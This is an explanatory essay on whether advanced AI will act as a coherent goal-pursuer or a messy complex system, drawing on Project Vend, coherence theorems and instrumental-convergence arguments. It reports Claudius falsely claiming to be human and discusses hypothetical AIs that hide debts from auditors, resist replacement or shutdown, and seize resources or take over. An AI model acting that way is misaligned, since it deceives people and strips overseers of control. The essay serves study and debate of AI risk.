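# Will advanced AI behave like a coherent optimizer or a messy complex system?

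## The two models and the several meanings of coherence

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about what a very capable AI system will be like. On one model, it will be a coherent optimizer, whose actions serve one steady set of goals across situations and over time. An observer who knew those goals could predict the system's results without being able to predict its methods, just as a spectator can expect a chess champion to win without predicting the moves. On the other model, it will be a complex system, like an ecosystem or a large organization, with many interacting parts whose combined behavior is hard to predict from the individual parts. Such a system might be highly capable and still act quite differently from one setting to the next, because different parts have the most influence in each.

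### Language models and agents

Most of the evidence comes from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. Software picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the picking usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers.

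Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining they adjust the numbers until the network predicts a vast body of mostly human writing as well as it can. Millions of people with incompatible aims produced that writing, and the network learns to continue any of it, from a legal brief to a forum quarrel. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the developers adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This stage helps turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and developers also use it to teach models to finish long tasks such as repairing software. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model before reinforcement learning as a dynamical system, something that moves from state to state by a rule, and not as an optimizer. Developers have to train it to optimize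 and also train it to optimize the right thing, and according to the paper it is unclear which of the two will prove more robust.

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a description of the situation and writes a command, perhaps to send an email or change a price. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent on a long job keeps notes and looks them up later. Any steadiness of purpose it shows over several weeks has to come from its training, its instructions and those notes.

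### An AI shopkeeper and two forecasts

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let such an agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

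The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly every customer worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but resumed offering them within days. For a day or so it also claimed to be human and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

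Suppose the shop were a large company and the AI manager far more capable, and something still went wrong. On the coherent model, the fault probably lies in the goal. The owners wanted honest profit, but training gave the manager a slightly different goal, such as the largest possible bank balance. Every department would work smoothly toward that balance, and some of the steps would horrify the owners. The manager might hide debts from auditors, or prevent anyone from replacing it, because it could not add to the balance after losing its post. Continued operation would be an instrumental goal, something a system seeks because it helps with many other goals. If the company were run again from the start, it should fail in the same direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) retells the standard version of this story, in which a paperclip company's AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories.

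The complex-system model predicts that the large company would fail more like the shop did. The manager would sign a contract one week and forget it the next, or treat two identical customers in opposite ways. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The harm could be enormous, but it would not advance any plan, including the AI's own.

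Claudius's record partly supports the second forecast. But Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and a steady eagerness to please would explain the discounts and free cubes fairly well. On that reading, Claudius was pursuing a goal with some consistency, but not the one in its instructions. Neither reading explains the blazer. In the second round of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used newer models, weeks at a loss largely disappeared, although employees could still talk the agent into absurd decisions, and one nearly got a colleague installed as chief executive. The newer models also had better tools and stricter procedures, so the improvement cannot be credited to the models alone.

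### Goals, utility functions and heuristics

A system has a goal in a weak sense if it tends toward some outcome at least some of the time. It has a goal in a strong sense if it pursues the outcome consistently and effectively, changing its methods when circumstances change. The coherent model assumes goals in something near the strong sense, though they may be many and complicated.

Economists and decision theorists make the strong sense precise with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed:

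EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Suppose Claudius must choose between a crate of cola that is certain to earn $20 and a crate of a novelty drink that has an even chance of earning $50 or nothing. If utility equals dollars earned, the novelty drink has the higher expected utility, 25 against 20. If the shop needs $20 to escape bankruptcy, Claudius's utility function can assign a very low value to earning nothing, which makes the cola the better choice. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines maximizing expected utility as always choosing the action with the highest such sum. An agent can meet that definition without storing any utilities, since the function may only be an outsider's summary of its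 choices.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works in a limited range of cases. For example, "Do what the customer asks" works well for a chatbot but would ruin a shopkeeper. On the complex-system model, a capable AI consists mostly of many such rules, and the context determines which ones are active.

The two models can overlap, because a system with many simple parts can have an emergent goal, one that the whole system tends toward even if no part was given that goal. An ant colony, for example, keeps itself fed although no ant has a plan for the colony. A researcher could therefore accept that a neural network is messy inside and still expect it to behave like an optimizer.

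Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known people who expect advanced AI to be coherent. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a skeptical blog post, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats advanced AI as though it had desires. The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues for the claim in its title and predicts that AIs that want things will arrive, even though language models have turned out not to want much. Hägele and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the general worry about powerful systems with the wrong goal.

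On the other side, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He is also an author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which tests the idea on language models. Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, takes a position somewhere between the two. She thinks there is pressure on AI systems to become more coherent but does not claim to know how strong it is.

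### What people mean by coherence

Much of the debate depends on what "coherent" means. The word has at least five meanings, and a system can be coherent in one sense and very incoherent in another.

Preference coherence means that a system's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, with no cycles or reversals. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to an orange and an orange to an apple lacks it. A smoker who always says she would rather be a non-smoker, but who tries to quit each year and gives up in February, shows preference coherence in her answers but lacks persistence. An observer who looked only at her smoking would doubt that she holds the ranking she states. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that ask a language model what it prefers without observing what it does.

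Behavioral coherence is how well one steady goal describes everything a system does. A thermostat is very coherent, since "keep the room at 20 degrees" describes all its behavior, but it could not carry out a task with three stages. Its coherence also depends on the situations in which it is observed. A hot cup held beside the sensor will make it switch off the heating in a freezing room. People and companies meet thousands of situations, so they have more chances to look inconsistent than a device that meets only a few.

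Task persistence is the ability to keep working effectively toward one goal over a long task. A large drug company may have it despite internal conflict, seeing a new medicine through ten years of trials while two of its divisions fight over the same budget and sell competing products.

Hägele and colleagues studied agreement between repeated attempts. They measured it with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a repeated mistake. A broken calculator that returns 7 for every sum gives perfect agreement between attempts but has no task persistence. A good poker player has one steady aim, to win money, but varies her play on purpose, because opponents would soon exploit a player who always bluffed with the same cards.

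The last meaning is the absence of conflict between a system's parts. A new firm of ten people may have very little conflict, with everyone working on one product, and still drop the product after three months for lack of stamina or cash. AI Impacts illustrates the opposite case with a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, so that it expands into textiles one week and cuts whatever lies outside its central business the next. Each executive might have perfect preference coherence, but the parts in conflict are the same company at different times. A smoker who tries to quit and relapses every year has the same problem within one person.

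These meanings have already been confused in print. For a small survey, Sohl-Dickstein asked colleagues to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by coherence, and explained the term in three ways. Two were about pursuing a single utility function or a consistent set of goals, and the third was about self-undermining behavior. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the later paper on the forum LessWrong, observed that a thermostat is more coherent than Google by the first two explanations simply because it has one well-defined goal, while the third concerns whether a system's parts work against one another. An agent with very convoluted values could do badly on the first two and well on the third.

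According to the critique, the paper slides from its technical measure to the everyday sense of the word. One of the paper's authors partly agreed in the same discussion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team had measured. That seems right, and it limits what the paper can establish about the other four meanings. Some evaluators already distinguish these properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test protocol called FIT-Eval, which scores an AI system separately for purpose (whether it forms and keeps a stable goal), temporal commitment (whether it maintains goals across time) and coherence.

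### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is whether capable systems are coherent, and it needs a separate answer for each of the five meanings. For example, Claudius kept running its shop for a month, more or less, but went back on a decision about discounts within a week.

Two findings on whether coherence grows with capability seem contradictory, but both may be true because they concern different properties. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work in which larger models have more internally consistent preferences. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent between attempts as models reasoned for longer, with mixed results for model size. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* also describes how developers now train models directly for self-consistency, for instance to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail.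 Coherence might therefore rise with capability because companies want a predictable product, even if greater capability does not itself produce coherence. For Sohl-Dickstein, coherence and capability rising together would be a warning sign whatever the cause.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks the danger from AI depends largely on how coherent it is. In this view, an incoherent AI threatens something like industrial accidents, and its faults show at every stage of development, while a very coherent AI with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverged. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disagrees, arguing that a nematode worm may well be more coherent than a human, but orcas are much safer living beside the worm. Part of this dispute is about how much coherence an AI needs to do harm. An AI agent would have to persist long enough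 to carry out the harmful steps, which could take a few hours or many years depending on the harm, but it would not need a single purpose behind everything else it did.

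## Do theorems show that a capable agent must have consistent goals?

For about fifteen years, people who worry about advanced AI have argued that an agent without consistent goals will waste things it values. They say a sufficiently capable agent would avoid this waste, so it will behave like a maximizer of expected utility. Many of them have added that theorems prove the claim about waste. Whether that is true depends on what the theorems assume about the agent.

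### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices under uncertainty amount to maximizing expected utility. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Their theorem rests on four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

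- Completeness: the agent considers X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. If both are true, it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it considers X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z, for every p between 0 and 1.
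- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Claudius's choice between the cola and the novelty drink illustrates where the utilities come from. We can assign a utility of 1 to earning $50 and 0 to earning nothing. Under the axioms, there is some probability of winning $50 that makes Claudius indifferent between a certain $20 and a gamble on $50 or nothing. If that probability is 0.7, then $20 has a utility of 0.7, and Claudius will choose the cola over the novelty drink, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility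 would leave Claudius's choices unchanged.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the theorem as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices. With 100 possible outcomes, the agent has 4,950 pairs and infinitely many lotteries to rank, but 100 numbers are enough to reproduce every choice. The theorem does not restrict those numbers. It also does not address losses, exploitation, or what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom.

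### Money pumps

The claim about waste comes from a different kind of argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent for each swap it likes. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and one cent, then A for B and one cent, then C for A and one cent. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again, three cents poorer. After ten thousand rounds it has lost $300, although every swap gave it something it preferred to what it had.

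This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leave it strictly worse off. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, a plan that is never better than some available alternative and is sometimes worse. Here the alternative was to keep C. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

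Eliezer Yudkowsky builds a general argument on examples like this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of them adapts the Allais paradox, an experiment in which many people break the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the certain million is better only if

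U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

and the 45% chance of $5 million is better only if

0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m).

Doubling both sides of the lower line gives the reverse of the upper one, so no utilities fit both answers.

Yudkowsky turns the inconsistency into a money pump. A switch is set to A, a certain $1 million, and its other position is B, a 90% chance of $5 million. In a minute someone will toss a coin, and the player will get whatever the switch is set to if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A is a certain $1 million again, so she pays another cent to move the switch back.

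Inconsistent choices can waste resources even when no trader is trying to exploit them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three people. If he bought the machine instead, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. An administrator whose spending can't be improved by such a swap behaves as though he had put a single price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he would be horrified to name one.

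Yudkowsky concludes that a very capable machine will look to humans as if it has probabilities and a utility function. He compares the theorems to many spotlights that all point at expected utility, and thinks no rival theory has comparable support. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine much smarter than people would make only mistakes they cannot notice, so it would still seem consistent to them. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls this a surprisingly simple argument for predicting the behavior of systems that do not yet exist, and traces it to Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

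In a footnote to the essay, Yudkowsky concedes that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. For rigorous mathematics he refers to results such as the complete class theorem, which he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Writers on AI have cited results to support the claim that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless some utility function represents its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these results and argued that none of them proves this claim.

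| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms amount to maximizing expected utility | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
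| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any link to losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has complained that critics often know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In a review beneath *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he doubts that this theorem should count as a coherence theorem. The complete class theorem is a better candidate because it does concern dominated strategies, so its assumption of completeness is important.

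An agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, which is compatible with completeness, and one more bill in either pot would make them prefer that pot. But a collector choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg might not make her prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. No utility function can represent it. The egg with the dollar needs a higher number than the egg alone, say 11 against 10. Any number for the album will be either below 11 or above 10, which implies a preference that the collector does not have.

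A dealer could try to exploit her. Call the egg alone A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. The collector starts with A+, and the dealer offers B for it. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The dealer then offers A for B, and since she does not prefer B to A, she may accept again. She now has the egg but not the dollar she started with.

An agent with circular preferences strictly prefers every swap it makes in the pump, but the collector could refuse either of her swaps without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that she never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+, she refuses A and keeps the album. If the dealer offered the egg with two dollars instead, the rule would allow her to take it.

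Thornley also argues that the rule never forces her to choose something she likes less. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose that after she gave up A+, the rule made her refuse one option for being worse than A+ and accept another that she liked even less. Both options would be worse than A+, so a collector who looked ahead would never have given up A+. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson presented money pumps for all four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so an agent with gaps can escape them too. Some researchers have since proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

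Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "theorem". Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch between states of the world, and no loop of switches would cost it money overall. If it would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and pay to go from state 2 to state 3, it must demand payment to go from state 3 back to state 1. This derives a fact about preferences from the absence of money pumps, so Shah thought coherence theorems plainly exist. Another critic called Thornley's title straightforwardly wrong, because the results Thornley listed are real theorems about a kind of coherence.

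Thornley answered that he had taken his definition from earlier writers, who used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. He accepted Shah's proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah had himself noted that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or merely left out an assumption, as people often do when they put theorems into ordinary English. Thornley's title could mislead readers into thinking the mathematics was false, but his objection about completeness holds under either definition of "coherence theorem".

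*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the missing theorem as a precise conjecture and disproves it with a game. A player can refuse to play and get 0, or she can name a whole number. If her number matches a hidden one, she gets −1, and otherwise +1. Refusing is not dominated, because whichever number she names might be the hidden one. But no maximizer of expected utility would refuse. Even if losing were a million times as bad as winning is good, she would only need to name a number with less than a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the hidden one. Such a number must exist, since the probabilities of infinitely many numbers add up to 1.

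The example requires infinitely many numbers. According to the post, the conjecture is true for games settled by a single move, but whether it is true for games with a fixed maximum length is unknown. A commenter thought that refusing every good bet is a mistake and should count as a dominated strategy. But calling a bet good already involves weighing outcomes by their odds, which the theorem was supposed to justify.

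The same discussion raised a problem for Thornley's rule. Suppose a woman turns down a suitor and then, following the rule, refuses every later one who is worse than him. She may end up alone. If she has no preference between being alone and marrying one of the later suitors, her strategy is not dominated, though few people would want that outcome. According to the post, the rule protects agents in games where they can keep what they hold until the end, but most games don't allow this.

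### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah's main objection would stand even if someone proved that capable agents must maximize expected utility. He argues that such a proof would predict nothing about what they do. Imagine a robot whose motors run on random numbers, so that it twitches on the floor. Now define a utility function over histories, where a history is everything that has happened so far:

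U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets the highest possible score at every step. If it breaks down, the function rewards breaking down at that moment. The same construction works for Claudius, which announced the end of its discount codes and then resumed them. Claudius counts as a perfect maximizer of a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those messages and prices, in that order.

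The twitching robot maximizes expected utility but isn't dangerous, so maximizing expected utility isn't enough to make an AI dangerous. Shah concludes that the usual worries, such as an AI gathering resources or resisting changes to its goals, concern goal-directed behavior, a narrower category that he identifies by intuition. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he objects to deriving that forecast from the theorems because it depends on facts about people and how they build things.

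In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, traced the problem to the word "outcome". He considers a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, she has wasted $150. If outcomes are whole histories, she may enjoy the round trip, and no series of choices could show that she is inconsistent.

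Yudkowsky must mean goals about states, since he treats a similar trip as an example of inconsistency. But Ngo points out that many ordinary goals are about histories. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded. Someone may want to play a song all the way through, and would not be content to play the last note with a false memory of the rest. People who care about keeping promises also care about what happened earlier. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and has new memories. An observer can call her inconsistent only by deciding that such differences don't matter, and that decision doesn't follow from any theorem. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

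Wentworth tried to show in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) that the theorems are informative once we fix what counts as an outcome. The paper concerns an agent that moves between states, one step at a time, in a world without chance, and cares only about its final state. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be able to stay where it is or move to any other room each minute, and care only about its position at noon. Its policy is to stay put. When it starts in the kitchen, it passes up the study, so the kitchen must be at least as valuable to it as the study. When it starts in the study, it passes up the kitchen, so the reverse must also hold. The two rooms are therefore equally valuable, and the same reasoning covers every other room, so staying put is optimal only if the robot does not care where it ends up.

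The full theorem covers all policies in such a world. If a policy's inconsistent choices link all the final states together, it is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Every other policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal. The theorem does not involve trades or anyone who exploits the agent. Wentworth argues that it extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. It does not cover uncertainty about the current state, which he considers its most important limitation.

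Wentworth agrees that if a designer may reward anything along the way, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. He concludes that consistency constrains agents that choose mainly for the sake of distant outcomes, but barely constrains agents that act for the sake of the moment. This answers the claim that the theorems have no content. A commenter beneath *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* then asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function that is mainly about distant outcomes.

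Thornley's collector is also a problem for this approach. Suppose she takes the album when the alternative is the egg with a dollar, takes the egg alone when the alternative is the album, and takes the egg with a dollar when the alternative is the egg alone. Each choice respects her preferences. The three choices are all optimal only if A, A+ and B have equal value, so by Wentworth's test she cares about none of them. But she would never give up the dollar for nothing. Wentworth represents values as numbers, which can't capture the gaps in her preferences.

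In 2026 the debate over Shah's objection resumed. A defender of the original argument wrote that it had always been about practice. In the defender's view, training that scores an AI on later results will penalize strategies that run in circles, so an AI with a strong preference for circular trades would not survive training. Another participant replied that this is a good argument, and that it supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, that the agent cares about outcomes. That premise comes from a claim about training, and the theorems do not help establish it.

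### Prediction and pressure toward coherence

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* he proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer of expected utility. To predict a chess program, most people would do better to ask what they would play if they wanted to win than to work through its code by hand. But a short computer program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot as well as a long program that models the universe and then looks up which twitch has the highest utility. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximizer.

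Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. His reply works against the version that depends on the observer. It works less well against the version about the shortest program, which does not depend on anyone's ignorance, but there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Another commenter pointed out that to check whether a proposed AI fits the definition, researchers would have to work out how it behaves, and by then they could see directly whether it deceives people.

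In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace objects to a different part of Shah's reasoning. She points out that Shah argues about what is logically possible, whereas a forecast needs only a change in probabilities. A consideration can make some behaviors much more common without making any behavior impossible. She also argues that an agent's consistency depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function for it.

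Her example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and has lost the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the assistant's internal preferences are just for having a membership, for a better membership and for money, and it weights them differently in each comparison, then it is losing money by its own standards, even though an outsider could claim that it wanted this sequence. It therefore has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and competitors without the flaw would have an advantage.

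Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one peculiar sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated such as a ride on a dolphin. She therefore thinks pressure toward coherence is usually also pressure toward goal-directed behavior. She does not claim that the pressure will succeed. Humans still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years under such pressure, though well-designed computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution a very long time. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

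In discussion, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Grace was describing how an agent with weak, conflicting goals might become one with strong goals. Shah thought this made sense but didn't know how strong the effect was. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He gave the example of the language model GPT-3, and questioned whether it could be said to care about anything.

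Ngo replied to Grace that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. If researchers define utility by behavior, Shah's objection applies. If they define it by the agent's internal preferences, they need to explain what those are. Grace's own explanation, in a footnote, is a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes, which again relies on behavior. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the number falls to zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and they have some relation to real health, but nobody can point to them in a human body.

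One respondent liked the comparison but drew the opposite lesson. They thought it would be a great advance if theorems showed that doctors who allocate treatment well must act as if patients had health points, even without a definition of injury. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors set priorities but said it would not help someone designing an artificial liver. Similarly, an outsider who knew an AI's utility function could predict its choices, but the theorems offer much less help to a developer who wants to know what goals training will produce.

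### What the theorems support

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences between lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy all four axioms. It gives no reason to expect that a particular AI will satisfy them. The money pump argument against circular preferences comes closer to a forecast. An agent with circular preferences loses what it values if those preferences stay fixed, it will pay for each swap, and it receives the necessary offers. A capable agent that notices the loss has a reason to remove the cycle. Experiments are needed to find out how often language models have such cycles.

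The complete class theorem applies to choices under uncertainty, but only for an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Wentworth's theorem limits the behavior of an agent that already assigns values to a distant outcome.

These results don't show that a capable system must have complete preferences or care about distant outcomes. As Ngo notes, they also don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although a capable agent would usually have a reason to protect the one it has. They concern whether an agent's preferences are coherent, not whether it persists at a task or behaves consistently across attempts. Most of the danger in the coherent model depends on the claim that advanced AI will pursue distant goals, and that claim has to rest on evidence about how developers train these systems and what they reward.

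## Predicting the result without predicting the method

The theorems do not determine what an advanced AI would want. People who expect a coherent optimizer have another argument that does not depend on the theorems. It starts from the fact that anyone can predict that a skilled person will succeed without knowing how.

### A chess champion and a drive to the airport

Yudkowsky made this argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the chess champion Garry Kasparov as his example. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster. To predict either player's next move, he could only name the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a belief about the outcome. He expects a game between them to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov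 has won. This forecast is vague, but a win by the other grandmaster would refute it.

Chess ratings turn such beliefs into numbers. Under the Elo system, a player with a rating d points above her opponent's has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players should each score 0.5. With a gap of 400 points the formula gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and with a gap of 800 points it gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. It becomes cruder for very large gaps, but nobody doubts who will win those games. Now suppose that a weak player watches the game and guesses the stronger player's move correctly 30% of the time. Her chance of guessing all the moves in a forty-move game is 0.3^40, or about one in a thousand billion billion. She can still expect the favorite to score 99 points in 100 games.

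Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. To predict that, he only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where the drive starts, whereas an astronomer who wants a precise forecast of the solar system has to calculate forward from where the planets are now.

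A commenter under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, pointed out that a predictable result does not require an intelligent agent. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in a thousand tosses the share of heads will almost certainly fall between 45% and 55%. The friend, unlike the coin, adjusts to interference and will find another road if the police close one. A coin that has landed heads a hundred times in a row will not make up for it with extra tails. The best evidence that a system is steering toward a result is that it still gets there after someone puts an obstacle in its way.

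Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to superhuman AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They claim that such an AI would defeat humanity, but they don't claim to know how. Skeptics often ask them for the steps. If the argument is sound, not knowing the steps does little to undermine it, just as a weak player's failure to find Kasparov's winning move doesn't show that Kasparov won't win.

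### What the forecast depends on

The forecast about Kasparov depends on a known goal, a large gap in skill and an environment that rewards skill.

A father teaching his small daughter chess may want her to win. Even if he outrated her by 1,500 points, an observer who relied on the ratings would then predict the wrong winner. The father's skill would help him make the loss look real. If Kasparov were only 100 points ahead of Mr. G, his expected score would be 0.64, and a bet on any one game would be risky. Kasparov would have no advantage at roulette, or at noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw. Similarly, the friend cannot reach the airport if the only bridge has collapsed.

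Nobody knows how much of the world resembles chess in this respect. Breaking into computer systems probably resembles it, because a better attacker can find flaws that others miss, but forecasting the weather a month ahead probably doesn't, because small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. A much more capable AI would have large advantages in some activities and hardly any in others, so its greater skill isn't enough to show that it would win a conflict with humanity.

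The goal is the hardest of the three to establish for an AI. The rules of chess define winning, and Kasparov has publicly devoted his career to it. Developers know what they reward, but a system can learn to pursue something else. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value the keys, and in a new environment with plenty of them, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It was steady and competent, but anyone who had predicted that it would open many chests would have been wrong.

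An observer who doesn't know a skilled AI's goal can predict only that the AI will achieve it, which rules out almost no outcomes. To predict a disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares need an outcome that would follow from nearly any goal.

### Useful means and actual pursuit

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2014 proposed such outcomes. Bostrom thinks an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, from making paperclips to calculating the digits of π. But he thinks the same instrumental goals would help with most of them: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. An AI that only wanted more digits of π could use more computers, and it could calculate nothing after someone switched it off. Humans might try to switch it off, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom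 hedged most of these claims, while Yudkowsky has been much more definite that everyone would die.

Several philosophers have objected that Bostrom too quickly infers what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. J. Dmitri Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he values his time more than the money, so he is not trying to become a billionaire. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk.

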